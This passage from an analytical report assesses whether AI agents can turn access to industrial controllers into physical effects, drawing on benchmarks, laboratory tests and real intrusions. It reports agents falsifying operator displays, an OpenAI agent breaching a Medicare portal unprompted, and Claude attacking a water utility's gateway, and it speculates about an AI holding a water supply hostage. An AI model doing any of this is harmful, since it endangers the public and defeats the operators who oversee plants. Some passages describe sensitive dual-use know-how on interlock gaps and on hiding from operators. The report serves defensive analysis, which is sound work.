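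Still, a state or criminal group could easily afford $536, and the expert would be harder to find. Once Claude understood the device-specific obstacle, it produced two working demonstrations within 12 minutes. An exploit for one unit would presumably also work on others of the same model running the same software, so an attacker would need to develop it only once.

Newer models may also need less steering already, since they are much better at breaking into office networks than Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the experiment. But GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the harder challenges in Irregular's tests, which included current hardware, so it would be rash to assume that closed devices have become easy.

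Most attackers don't need this skill. Many PLCs accept ordinary commands from any machine that can reach them, and Forescout agrees that attackers usually have easier options than an exploit. An exploit is worthwhile when an attacker wants finer control than those commands allow, for instance over a device's safety logic. In earlier research, the company used the original exploit in a scenario where an attacker overrides a movable bridge's safety system, which took substantial expertise. The difficulty of exploiting closed devices therefore protects a plant mostly against elaborate attacks, which are also the most likely to need an accurate understanding of the process.

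### What a mistake costs

After the exploit worked, the researchers asked Claude to extend it into a lasting way to control the PLC from outside. Claude wrote and tested increasingly complex programs on the device until one permanently disabled it.

The company lost one PLC, but an intruder making the same mistake in a plant would lose the access it was trying to secure. Staff would probably notice that something was wrong, and they would then replace the dead unit and might look for the cause. Smaller errors can also give an attacker away. The controller crashed repeatedly during the earlier attempts, and Forescout advises operators to watch for repeated crashes as a possible sign of an attack.

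Much of what agents do well depends on being able to retry after a failure. In AISI's ranges they form a guess, test it and try again, and ALOHA retries a failed step automatically. Suppose an attack has 100 steps and each works 98% of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, it succeeds about 13% of the time. If the agent can repeat each failed step once with the same chance of success, the attack succeeds about 96% of the time. Results from simulated networks, where nearly every step allows another try, may therefore greatly overstate how well the same agent would do on equipment that a wrong step can destroy.

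This risk is concentrated in the few steps that alter a controller or its software. An agent can read a stolen manual repeatedly without harming anything, and it can retry most of the work in the office network. An agent that recognized the risky steps could take more care over them, but in this experiment Claude evidently didn't see the danger in time.

An attacker can reduce the risk by practising on an identical device. The researchers were in effect doing this, and after the accident they could have bought another unit and continued. An attacker with money can practise on a standard PLC. This is much harder with equipment when only a dozen units exist, and an AI running on stolen computers would need a person to buy and connect the hardware. An attacker who practises on a single controller also learns little about the pumps and tanks attached to the real one.

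How much a mistake matters depends on what the attacker is trying to achieve. An attacker who aims only to stop a plant may be satisfied if a mistake disables a controller. An AI trying to hold a water supply hostage needs the controller to keep working and following its commands, so the same mistake defeats its purpose. An error-prone agent is therefore more dangerous when it aims to cause damage than when it aims to control infrastructure covertly. Attacking hundreds of plants at once would also multiply the accidents that could expose it.

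An AI working with the operator's permission could make the same mistake. Forescout considers this a more immediate risk than an agent deciding by itself to attack a controller. But the operator can have the AI practise on a spare unit and can replace any controller it breaks. The AI may also keep its access if the operator believes the failure was an honest mistake, whereas an intruder that causes the same damage could be discovered if anyone investigates.

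## Whether AI agents can turn access to a controller into a physical effect

A controller can accept a command without anything happening in the plant. Turning an accepted command into a physical effect takes process knowledge, and the knowledge premise is that an AI could acquire this much faster than human attackers have, perhaps during the attack itself. In August 2026 Zhou and colleagues published PLCBench, which they believe is the first test of this on real controllers. AI agents that could already reach a controller met a harmful physical objective in 75 of 240 runs, and the best model did so in 38 of its 48 runs. The plants were simulated, though, so how well the results apply to real plants depends heavily on what the simulations left out.

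### Real controllers and simulated plants

PLCBench is a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which real controllers run a simulated physical process. Zhou and colleagues used commercial PLCs from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. Ten times a second, a computer calculated the state of the simulated plant, such as the water level in a tank, and sent it to the PLC as if it came from a sensor. The PLC ran its control program and sent commands to the simulated pumps or heaters, and the computer then calculated their effect on the plant. The agents therefore had to deal with the quirks of real controllers, but there was no physical machinery to damage.

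Each PLC controlled four processes in turn. The simplest was the water level in a single tank, and the next was the temperature of a heated process. A third combined level and temperature, which affected each other. The hardest had four connected tanks, so filling one also changed the others. Each time, the agent had to push the plant into an abnormal state and keep it there for 30 seconds. With the four tanks, this meant raising one far above its normal level while another stayed within its usual range.

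Five models attempted every combination of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each agent started with the PLC's network address, a description of the process, the objective, and a tool that showed the state of the plant. It also had general programming tools and public software for communicating with industrial devices. It wasn't told which protocol the PLC used, which of the PLC's stored values affected the process, or what the control program did. Each run was limited to 100 actions and one hour, and the average run took about half an hour.

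An agent may report that it has flooded a tank when it hasn't, so Zhou and colleagues ignored the agents' accounts. They scored each run afterwards from a log of the agent's actions, a recording of the network traffic, a list of the values the process used, and the simulator's record of the plant. Fixed rules turned these records into six yes-or-no results, so nobody had to judge whether a run had succeeded.

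Before testing the agents, the researchers ran each of the 16 set-ups for an hour without one to confirm that the process stayed normal. They also ran a hidden script, written with full knowledge of the set-up, to confirm that the objective was achievable. These checks made it unlikely that an agent failed because of a fault in the test. But they also meant that a well-informed attacker could defeat every plant in PLCBench, so the success rates don't apply to a plant whose protections make the attacker's objective impossible.

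### Where the runs ended

The agent found the service through which the PLC exchanges data in 191 of the 240 runs. It read data from the PLC in 142 runs and changed some value in 141. In 137 runs, it changed a value that the process used. It pushed the process outside its normal range for at least 5 seconds in 115 runs, and held the full objective for 30 seconds in 75.

In 98 of the failed runs, agents never read anything from the PLC, and in 62 they changed a relevant value but couldn't complete the objective. Only five failed between those two points. Once an agent could read from one of these controllers, it could almost always change a relevant value. Zhou and colleagues had deliberately set the controllers up to accept changes, so the result may not apply to PLCs that restrict them. It does apply to the many PLCs that accept a well-formed command from any machine.

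The overall success rate of 31% averages models that performed very differently, and an attacker would presumably choose the best one. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 79% of its runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 92%. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15 of 48, Kimi K2.7 in nine, Sonnet 5 in eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro in five. GPT 5.5 was also quicker, succeeding in 28 runs by the fiftieth action, compared with seven for the next best model at that point.

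GPT 5.5 was the only model to succeed at least once with every combination of PLC and process, though it succeeded all three times with only nine of the 16. Inconsistent success might not deter an attacker who can try repeatedly. But a failed attempt on a working plant could alter the process and alarm the operator, whereas Zhou and colleagues restored the PLC and the process to their starting state after every run.

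Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the five models. In August, an attacker who wanted a model free of its developer's supervision may therefore have had to accept a much less capable one. AISI has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If the same lag applies to this sort of work, a downloadable equivalent of GPT 5.5 should arrive around the end of 2026.

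### Getting the controller to respond

Zhou and colleagues identify two barriers, an unfamiliar interface and a process that is hard to steer. The interface caused hardly any trouble on two of the four PLCs, where agents read data in 118 of 120 runs. On the third, they found the right service in all 60 runs but read data in only 12. On the fourth, they found the service in only 12 runs and read data in all of those.

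Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 never read any data from the two difficult PLCs in 72 runs, while GPT 5.5 read data from one in 9 of 12 runs and from the other in 7 of 12. The weaker models weren't giving up early. On one of these PLCs, 48 runs found a service but couldn't use it, and 40 of those runs used up all 100 actions.

The experiment can't show whether some protocols resist AI better than others, because each protocol appeared on only one PLC, and the device, its session requirements and the available software varied along with the protocol. Zhou and colleagues also ran the four processes on a software controller that used one widely supported protocol. Agents changed a relevant value in all 60 of those runs, compared with 57% of the runs on real PLCs. In the runs where they changed a relevant value, agents succeeded 50% of the time on the software controller and 55% of the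 time on the real PLCs.

So the interface barrier seems to be mostly the difficulty of getting the right software to work with the device. An attacker could remove much of this barrier in advance by buying the same model of PLC and writing a suitable tool, as Keppler and colleagues did for substations. Zhou and colleagues call this sort of difficulty "friction" and recommend that operators restrict who can reach engineering services instead of relying on an unusual protocol to keep attackers out.

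### Getting the process to obey

A relevant change often has little effect because control loops are designed to correct disturbances. If an agent lets more water into a tank, the PLC may open the drain. If it turns up the heat too far, the overheating protection cools the process. The agent therefore has to find a combination of changes that brings the plant to the intended state and keeps it there, using only the responses it can observe.

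The difficulty varied greatly with the process, at least for the weaker models. The table uses Zhou and colleagues' full published results. It covers only runs in which the agent had already changed a value the process used, and shows how many of those met the full objective.

| Process | GPT 5.5 | The other four models |
|---|---|---|
| Level in one tank | 9 of 11 | 16 of 23 |
| Temperature | 10 of 10 | 10 of 26 |
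| Level and temperature together | 11 of 11 | 8 of 23 |
| Four connected tanks | 8 of 8 | 3 of 25 |

For the other four models, the success rate fell from 70% on the single tank to 12% on the four connected tanks, which they often couldn't disturb for even 5 seconds. On the two processes that involve temperature, agents nearly always caused a disturbance, but many could not bring the process to the required state. This was especially common with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which disturbed the process in 20 of the 23 runs in which it changed a relevant value, but met the objective in only five.

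GPT 5.5 shows no such pattern. Once it had made a relevant change, it failed only twice, both times on the single tank, and it always succeeded on the harder processes. Its other eight failures came before it had made a relevant change, all on the two PLCs with difficult interfaces. The process was therefore hardly a barrier for the best model in the test. This is surprising if one expects process knowledge to be the last thing an AI acquires, and it suggests that the four processes were too easy to show GPT 5.5's limits.

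### What better data changed

The researchers then repeated 90 of the runs, this time also showing the agents intermediate quantities, such as the state of the heater and how far the temperature was from its target, and summaries of recent readings. The agents still didn't know the protocol, the control program or which stored value did what. These runs covered the two PLCs with easy interfaces and every process except the single tank.

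In runs where agents changed a relevant value, they met the objective in 38 of 86 (44.2%) with the basic view and 57 of 89 (64.0%) with the richer view. Agents found the PLC and read from it every time with both views, so the richer view helped later, when they had to steer the process.

All of the gain came from the four weaker models, since GPT 5.5 succeeded in all 18 of its runs either way. The weaker models went from 20 successes in 72 runs to 39, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They improved most on the process that combines level and temperature, from 7 successes in 24 runs to 18. On the four tanks, they improved only from 3 successes to 6.

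Good process data can therefore partly make up for a weaker model. An intruder would have to find such data, whereas an operator who lets an AI monitor the plant gives the AI that data. Zhou and colleagues advise operators to keep access to detailed monitoring data separate from permission to change anything, but they don't suggest withholding the data from the people who run the plant.

Agents that received only rough readings succeeded in 3 of 12 extra runs on a software version of the four-tank process. With ordinary readings, they had succeeded in 5 of 15 runs. There were too few runs to show whether rough readings hinder an attacker, and the extra runs didn't cover every model equally.

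### Is missing knowledge only "eroding friction"?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that complex protocols, undocumented data and limited knowledge of the target can slow an agent down but can't be relied on to stop it. They call these obstacles "eroding friction", because a capable agent can work out what it doesn't know during the attack. If they are right, an AI doesn't need the years of preparation that Stuxnet took, or even stolen engineering drawings, because it can change something, watch what happens and try again.

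*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an earlier report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that attackers would use machine learning to model industrial processes. It expected this to reduce the number of failed attacks by advanced attackers, but not to help less sophisticated ones. In PLCBench, the agent modelled the process itself by experiment. It needed an address, a description of the process, an objective and a view of the plant's state, but no expert guidance. This seems to remove the main reason for expecting only advanced attackers to benefit.

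However, PLCBench compares five models at a single point in time, so it doesn't show the change over time that "eroding" describes. The gap between GPT 5.5 and the rest shows that some models are much better at overcoming the obstacles than others. It's reasonable to infer that later models will be better still, particularly as OpenAI has since released stronger ones, but nobody has published PLCBench results for those.

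A bigger problem is that the agents learned by trial and error, which works only when experiments are quick and mistakes have few consequences. A simulated tank responds quickly, and the hidden scripts, which had the answers built in, met every objective in under six minutes. A town's water tank can take hours to fill, so an agent that needs dozens of experiments to understand it would spend days on them, and each experiment might set off an alarm.

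An attacker also can't learn everything by trial and error. An agent can learn how to raise a water level by raising it a little and lowering it again, but it can't learn what will destroy a particular compressor this way, because the successful experiment would be the attack. This is why the makers of Stuxnet needed a mock-up. An AI may know the general answer from textbooks, as the attackers on the Israeli food producer evidently did from experience with refrigeration, but then it is relying on existing knowledge rather than on what it can find out during the attack.

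The simulated processes were probably familiar to the models, too. Zhou and colleagues adapted the four-tank process from a laboratory exercise that has been in the engineering literature since 2000, so the models' training data most likely included descriptions of it. A chemical plant with a proprietary reaction and thirty years of undocumented modifications would be much less familiar.

The phrase "eroding friction" therefore seems right for unfamiliar interfaces and for steering a simple process that gives quick feedback, as in many small water systems. The experiment doesn't show that the knowledge needed to damage a machine, or to run an unusual plant against its operators' wishes, is becoming less of a barrier.

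### How far the test resembles a working plant

Several things were in the agents' favour:

- They could reach the PLC from the start, whereas an intruder would first have to get into the control network.
- The PLC accepted changes from them.
- They had a description of the process and a clear physical objective.
- They could see the true state of the plant as it responded.

The tests also left out most of the obstacles an attacker would face. No operator was watching, and no independent safety system could intervene. Each run involved one PLC and one simplified process, without the neighbouring equipment that might compensate for a disturbance or make it worse. Zhou and colleagues say they did not evaluate equipment damage, effects across a plant, or how operators would respond.

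Operators might make a large difference, because the agents tended to disturb the process before they succeeded. The median disturbance came at the agent's 26th action and the median success at its 42nd, and in a staffed control room an alarm might well have sounded between the two. Of the 115 runs that disturbed the process, 40 got no further, even though nobody intervened. But the researchers didn't measure how long a person would have had to respond, and at an unstaffed pumping station there may be nobody within an hour's drive.

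However, the rules restricted the agents in ways that wouldn't restrict a real attacker. They couldn't alter the control program, change the controller's configuration or send commands in a continuous loop. The agents also had no human help, and the researchers counted refusals as failures. An attacker with a week and a spare PLC to practise on would be much more likely to succeed than an agent with an hour and no preparation.

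Thirty seconds is also a short time. It is enough to show that an agent has overcome the control program's corrections, which is a real achievement, but a run counted as a success even if the plant recovered immediately afterwards. The result is therefore good evidence that AI could cause a brief physical disturbance, but very weak evidence that it could keep control of a plant long enough to make threats.

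### Booz Allen's robot arm

PLCBench begins at the controller, so it can't show whether an agent could reach it and then cause a physical effect in one continuous attack. Booz Allen Hamilton's laboratory tests, made public in October 2026, come closer. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a mock manufacturing plant in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of office and industrial devices. The plant had real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm, on a network layered like a working factory's.

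The models met all eight of the company's objectives. They mapped the network, matched equipment to known weaknesses, wrote working exploits and moved into the systems that run production. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it. The testers told the models where the network boundaries were but gave them no engineering documents or advice about industrial systems.

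The models also recovered from mistakes. In one test a model tried to change the operators' display but edited the wrong version. It detected that nothing had changed, found the version in use and replaced the picture in the control room. The same model found one gateway with open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. According to Pogorelec, it identified that it could command those PLCs while making the operators' screens "lie". An intruder able to do both could keep staff from noticing the kind of disturbance PLCBench measured.

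Moving a robot arm is a real physical effect, with no simulation involved, but an arm is built to move on command. Nothing in the arm counteracted the command the way PLCBench's control loops did, and the model didn't have to learn how a process behaves. The arm test is better evidence that an AI can reach real equipment than that it could cause harm once there. The models also paused for a person's approval before any physical action, so the tests don't show what they would have done without that approval step.

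Meeting all eight objectives also doesn't show how often the models' attempts succeed, because a model may fail several times before it meets an objective. Pogorelec mentions that firewalls and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and on one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often got around such obstacles by switching to another method.

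The AI agents mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. Pogorelec thinks the main change is speed, since a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. Ordinary precautions, such as changing the passwords, would have made the laboratory harder to attack. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in persuading operators to take such precautions, and its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems and over 200 specialists.

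Agents have now completed each part of an attack somewhere, but neither experiment covers a whole attack on a working process. Combining the parts is arguably the hardest task, so there is some room for optimism about defence. However, GPT 5.5, which did best at the controller, is no longer close to the best model available.

### What safety systems would still prevent

The plants in PLCBench had protections, which were part of the same control program that the agents were trying to influence. Most of the protections worked as designed, but the agents could still succeed because the protections didn't cover every abnormal state. In the single tank, the objective began a little below the level at which the PLC would force the tank to drain. In the heated process, it began just below the temperature that would trigger the overheating protection.

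The other two gaps involved combinations of variables. When the water got too high in the process that combined level and temperature, the protection acted on the water but not the heater. The four-tank process had protection against an extreme level in any upper tank, but not against an unusual difference between the upper tanks' levels. Zhou and colleagues stress that these gaps belong to their benchmark programs and are not flaws in the manufacturers' products. Whether real plants have similar gaps depends on how thoroughly their engineers considered states that rarely arise by accident.

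A safety instrumented system would help with only part of this. Because it is separate from the PLC, an intruder who controls the PLC can't simply switch it off or feed it false readings. Zhou and colleagues recommend this separation where the consequences of failure are serious enough. But if the system triggers at the same levels as the protections in PLCBench, it leaves the same gaps. For example, an independent switch near the brim of a tank won't react when the tank is unusually full but not about to overflow.

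An attacker's ability to stay below a safety limit may matter less than it seems. Engineers are supposed to set the limit where danger begins, with some margin. If they have, an attacker who stays below it can spoil a product or waste water, but can't cause an explosion. The worrying cases are those where two readings are each acceptable but dangerous in combination. An attacker can look for such combinations, which seldom arise by accident.

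The safety system also has to be out of the attacker's reach. Triton's makers got into one at a Saudi plant, although their mistakes then caused it to shut the plant down. In the Booz Allen laboratory, a model found a protective relay, a device that trips circuit breakers when it senses an electrical fault. The model identified the relay as important for safety from its network traffic and devised a way to impersonate equipment that the relay was trying to contact. Pogorelec says this could have led to control under the right conditions, so the model may not have gained control. But a protective device that communicates over the plant's network is at least open to attack, and AI can evidently identify one without an engineer's help.

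Some physical limits don't depend on any computer. A pump can deliver only so much water, whatever its settings. An overflow pipe carries away the excess, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure reaches a set level. Someone has to visit the site to change any of these. They restrict an AI with perfect process knowledge as much as an ignorant one, and they work the same way whether an intruder or an authorised AI gives the commands. An operator worried about clever attackers could reasonably spend money on these before buying more software.

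Large, heavy equipment also slows an attack, because a tank or furnace of that size takes time to reach a dangerous state. Staff can use that time to intervene, but only if they know something is wrong, and an attacker who falsifies the screens takes away much of that time. A gauge on the tank itself gives some protection against this if someone looks at it.

All these protections are much better at preventing damage than at keeping a plant running. A safety system usually protects equipment by stopping it, so an attacker who wants an outage can get one by pushing the process until the system trips. The attacker doesn't need to understand the process well or defeat any protection.

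After a shutdown, the operator can disconnect the controls and run the plant by hand if the staff know how. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The figure was relayed by an industry coalition that campaigns for more spending on industrial security. Many of the other organisations may also be able to maintain a reduced service. But an attacker who could keep forcing shutdowns for more than two days would put most of these organisations under pressure without damaging any equipment.

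## What has happened in real intrusions involving AI

As of early December 2026, no real intrusion run largely by AI was publicly known to have caused a confirmed physical effect at an industrial site. In laboratories, AI agents have moved a robot arm and pushed simulated tanks out of their normal range. In real intrusions, attackers have used AI to explore a water utility's office network and to write software for tampering with controllers. The closest an AI agent is publicly known to have come to a working plant's controls is a login page it couldn't get past.

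Most of this evidence comes from governments, whose warnings rarely name victims, and from security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they describe.

### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. The security company Gambit recovered a collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to help examine the intrusion at one victim, the Monterrey metropolitan area's water and drainage utility. Dragos studied more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts written by AI.

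The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and revise the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data and write up the results in Spanish. Claude's main program was 17,000 lines long and relied on publicly known techniques. Another program, for controlling infected machines, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Gambit found that several of the organisations had been breached using manual methods, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive.

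The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and gave Claude a broad instruction to gather intelligence across it. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had set out to reach industrial equipment. While mapping the network, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between plant and office and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Claude identified the gateway as a strategically important target because it could lead to the plant. The login page asked only for a password, so Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically in large numbers. None of them worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had got into the control systems.

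Claude chose the gateway unprompted only in a limited sense, because someone who asks for intelligence about a network presumably wants to know which machines matter. But the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied the missing knowledge within hours of gaining access to the network. That supports part of the knowledge premise, since an attacker no longer needs to know what a gateway looks like to find one. It does not show whether Claude could have learned how Monterrey's pumps behave.

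The failed login is only mildly reassuring. In Booz Allen's laboratory, AI agents got into equipment mostly through default passwords, and the utility had evidently chosen a better one. The intrusion also took place before the release of Mythos Preview and the Astra models, and a newer model might have looked for a flaw in the gateway instead of guessing passwords. Dragos, which sells monitoring products, concludes that firewalls, password changes and patching will become less effective on their own, and that operators also need to monitor their control networks. That may well be right, although a password kept the attacker out in this case.

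### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

By August 2026 other attackers were targeting controllers directly. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA), describes how they use internet scanning services to find Siemens PLCs that are exposed online and poorly protected. They then use AI to write scripts that can read and change what a PLC stores, including its control program, and disguise these scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The targets are mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings, and include some PLC models designed for safety functions.

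These attackers don't need to break into an office network first, because the operators have left the PLCs reachable from the internet. The agencies confirm that the attackers are doing reconnaissance and developing tools, but are less clear about whether they have taken control of the PLCs. In one passage, the agencies list changing stored values, possibly as a test, among the attackers' current activities, but in another they describe the attackers as reading data now to prepare for making changes later.

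The agencies report no physical effect. They list safety incidents and equipment damage only as possible results of unauthorised access. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks.

AI's contribution is also hard to judge. The agencies write that it dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to attack industrial systems, but they give no measurements and don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. The scripts rely on free software that handles communication with Siemens controllers, so a competent programmer could have written something similar without AI. AI probably helps most when attackers lack that skill, or when they want to keep changing a tool until it works on a particular controller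 model.

The agencies think the attackers are probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later. If so, they may have caused no damage so far more because they are waiting than because they lack the skill.

### The FBI's warning about automated campaigns

On 5 December 2026 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation warned that attackers had been automating most of the work of an intrusion since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns that use AI agents for everything from reconnaissance to data theft. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Federal agencies use the term because of a Trump administration executive order, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

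Much of the warning is about ARTEX, a free program that its developer released in July 2026 for authorised security testing. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, and its agents divide the goal into steps, run the tools and use the results to choose what to try next. The developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to legitimate testers. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the agents.

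The FBI describes no case in which one of these campaigns reached an industrial control system. The methods it lists, such as probing login pages and testing stolen or guessed passwords, are for attacking office systems and cloud services. The phrase "critical infrastructure" can mislead here because the FBI includes government and law enforcement in it, and an attack on a power company's payroll system would also count. The FBI's earlier alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), includes energy and manufacturing companies among the targets, but the methods it describes are also for office and cloud systems.

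CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) adds that the agency has responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. The Hacker News points out that CISA doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins, and the two numbers can differ greatly. According to the FBI's November alert, attackers in one campaign gained access to more than 2,250 customers of a compromised supplier, but The Hacker News, citing Microsoft, reports only that the attackers' agents tried to sign in to that many.

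In another campaign, the attackers targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine, a success rate under 5%. That may be enough for espionage, particularly if some of the nine are foreign ministries, but it would be much less useful to an attacker who needed control of particular power stations.

In some cases, the attackers gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. Townsend published a time for reaching the control network in Booz Allen's laboratory, but nobody has published one for a real plant.

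Real attackers also tend not to use the models that did best in the laboratory. The FBI says that those running ARTEX mostly choose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which is cheap and resists little when an attack is presented as a security test. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, presumably more capable than the Flash models, did worst of the five models in PLCBench. The difference in models may therefore explain part of the gap between laboratory results and real intrusions, and that part should narrow as open-weight models improve.

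### Physical attacks without AI

Intrusions of any kind rarely have physical effects, so it is less surprising that none have been confirmed from AI-run intrusions. Waterfall, a security vendor, counted 57 attacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, roughly one every six days, and criminals and states attempt far more intrusions than that.

If attacks with physical consequences continued at the same rate in 2026, about 19 would have taken place from August to November, the four months when ARTEX was in use. If AI agents ran a tenth of such attacks on average, we would expect about two AI-run attacks in that period, with a 15% chance of none. If they ran one in fifty, the chance of none would be nearly 70%. A few months without a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that AI agents can't cause physical effects.

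Intruders can damage control equipment without stopping a plant, as happened in an attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025. According to CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, the attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. At the wind and solar farms, they damaged control and communications equipment, and grid operators lost contact with the sites, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the attackers' data-wiping program, and customers kept their heating.

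People planned the attack in Poland, though CERT Polska suspected that a language model had written part of the wiping program the attackers used on the manufacturer. The attack was still mostly human, but human and AI attacks are becoming harder to distinguish now that attackers use AI for ordinary programming.

The Polish attackers wanted to destroy things and had access to dozens of sites at once, but they disabled equipment instead of controlling it, and the turbines kept turning. If they had known more about how the farms operated, they might have interrupted the supply. They might also have decided that losing some small generators wouldn't matter much to the grid.

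### Spoiled food across Europe

The largest recent physical attacks were on refrigerators. In October 2026, attackers took over temperature controls in hundreds of shops, mainly in France. The Paris prosecutor's office put the number of victims at around 700 (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). Three weeks later, a second wave hit stores in at least seven countries: Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden (gHale, 2026, *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning*). Attackers also hit refrigeration at blood banks (Arghire, 2026, *US Agencies Urge Organizations to Harden Refrigeration Controllers*).

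The attacks on fridges in European shops help show what an attacker needs, but they shouldn't be counted as evidence of what AI can do, because nobody had publicly identified the attackers when the second wave struck. Chan, Burrows and Hadjicostis (2026), in *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*, report that French investigators traced the October attacks to outdated remote-control modules, many of which no longer received security updates. One Swedish supermarket found its fridges and freezers set to 50°C, and a butcher in Athens found a unit set to 150°C.

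The attackers caused physical effects on a large scale with almost no process knowledge. The damage amounted to tons of food and millions of euros. But at the Athens shop, a technician took only two hours to regain control of the temperature that morning, and the meat survived. Staff then turned off the unit's Wi-Fi connection.

The second wave suggests that an attacker can reveal an access route without losing it. The October attacks had warned the whole industry, yet the same kind of attack still worked three weeks later. A second attack would surely be harder at a single well-run plant, but among thousands of shops with old equipment and no security staff, some will be slow to disconnect. The attackers made no known demand, though, and it's not obvious what they could have gained by threatening to spoil more food.

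A count of attacks like Waterfall's doesn't easily capture the scale of this kind of attack. If the October wave counts as one attack, its 700 victims add only one to the total. If AI makes it easier to attack many similar devices at once, the number of affected sites could rise steeply while the number of attacks barely changes.

### An AI agent that nobody sent

In Monterrey and in the campaigns that the FBI describes, a person decided to attack. The claim that break-ins make an operator's refusal irrelevant is partly about an AI breaking in on its own initiative, and there is much less evidence for that.

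In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without a human attacker directing it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

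The breach shows that an AI can enter a protected system without a criminal or a spy telling it to. It also shows that an organisation's own decision about AI may matter little, since someone else's agent can enter its systems without permission. It doesn't show that the agent was seeking power, or that it could have reached a control network. A data portal is built for use over the internet, whereas an agent attacking a well-separated plant would have to get through several more barriers.

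If a plant's control systems are poorly separated from other networks, an agent looking for information could come across a controller on the open internet that accepts commands from anyone, and it might stop a pump without intending to. Such an accident would give the agent no leverage, because it wouldn't be in a position to threaten anyone.

The Monterrey attack and the Medicare breach each support part of the argument. In Monterrey, a person started the attack, but Claude picked out an industrial target that nobody had asked for. In Australia, an agent got into a system without a human attacker, but the system held data rather than controlling equipment. There is no public case of an AI deciding for itself to enter a plant and then gaining control of the equipment.

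### Lack of ability or lack of motive

If AI agents can do so much in a laboratory, either something prevents them from doing it in real plants or the people directing them don't want them to.

There is good evidence that the attackers lacked a motive to disrupt industrial systems. Criminals can profit more easily from stealing data than from stopping a pump. The FBI reports that criminals used ARTEX to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. States that want secrets also have good reason not to cause a blackout. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The campaign produced "a handful of ...". The Monterrey attacker also seems to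 have wanted data, and might have had no use for the water utility's pumps.

The refrigeration attacks support the same explanation. The controllers were old and exposed, and changing a temperature takes no expertise. Attackers could presumably have done this years earlier, so the attacks probably happened in October because somebody then wanted to carry them out. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reports that hackers had been probing the systems for weeks beforehand, which would suggest a plan rather than a sudden breakthrough.

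Lack of ability is a better explanation for the absence of ambitious attacks. The attackers in Poland clearly wanted to do harm, but the power stayed on. Claude tried to enter the gateway in Monterrey and failed. Dragos concludes from its investigations that attackers aren't yet using AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that current models don't give them new capabilities specific to industrial systems. Dragos has little commercial reason to play down the threat, which makes its conclusion more credible. But models have improved a great deal since the Monterrey intrusion, and several of the laboratory results that suggest otherwise date from August 2026 or later.

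So the two explanations probably apply to different attacks. Disrupting a poorly protected site for a few hours mostly takes a motive, while keeping control of a region's power supply takes abilities that nobody has yet shown outside a laboratory, and perhaps not even in one.

If weaker sites are safe because attackers lack a motive, that could change quickly. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, links the Iranian attacks on American controllers in spring 2026 to US and Israeli military action against Iran shortly before. Human attackers' restraint is also weak evidence of how an AI pursuing its own goals would behave, although their failures are still some evidence of how hard these attacks are.

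### What the public record leaves out

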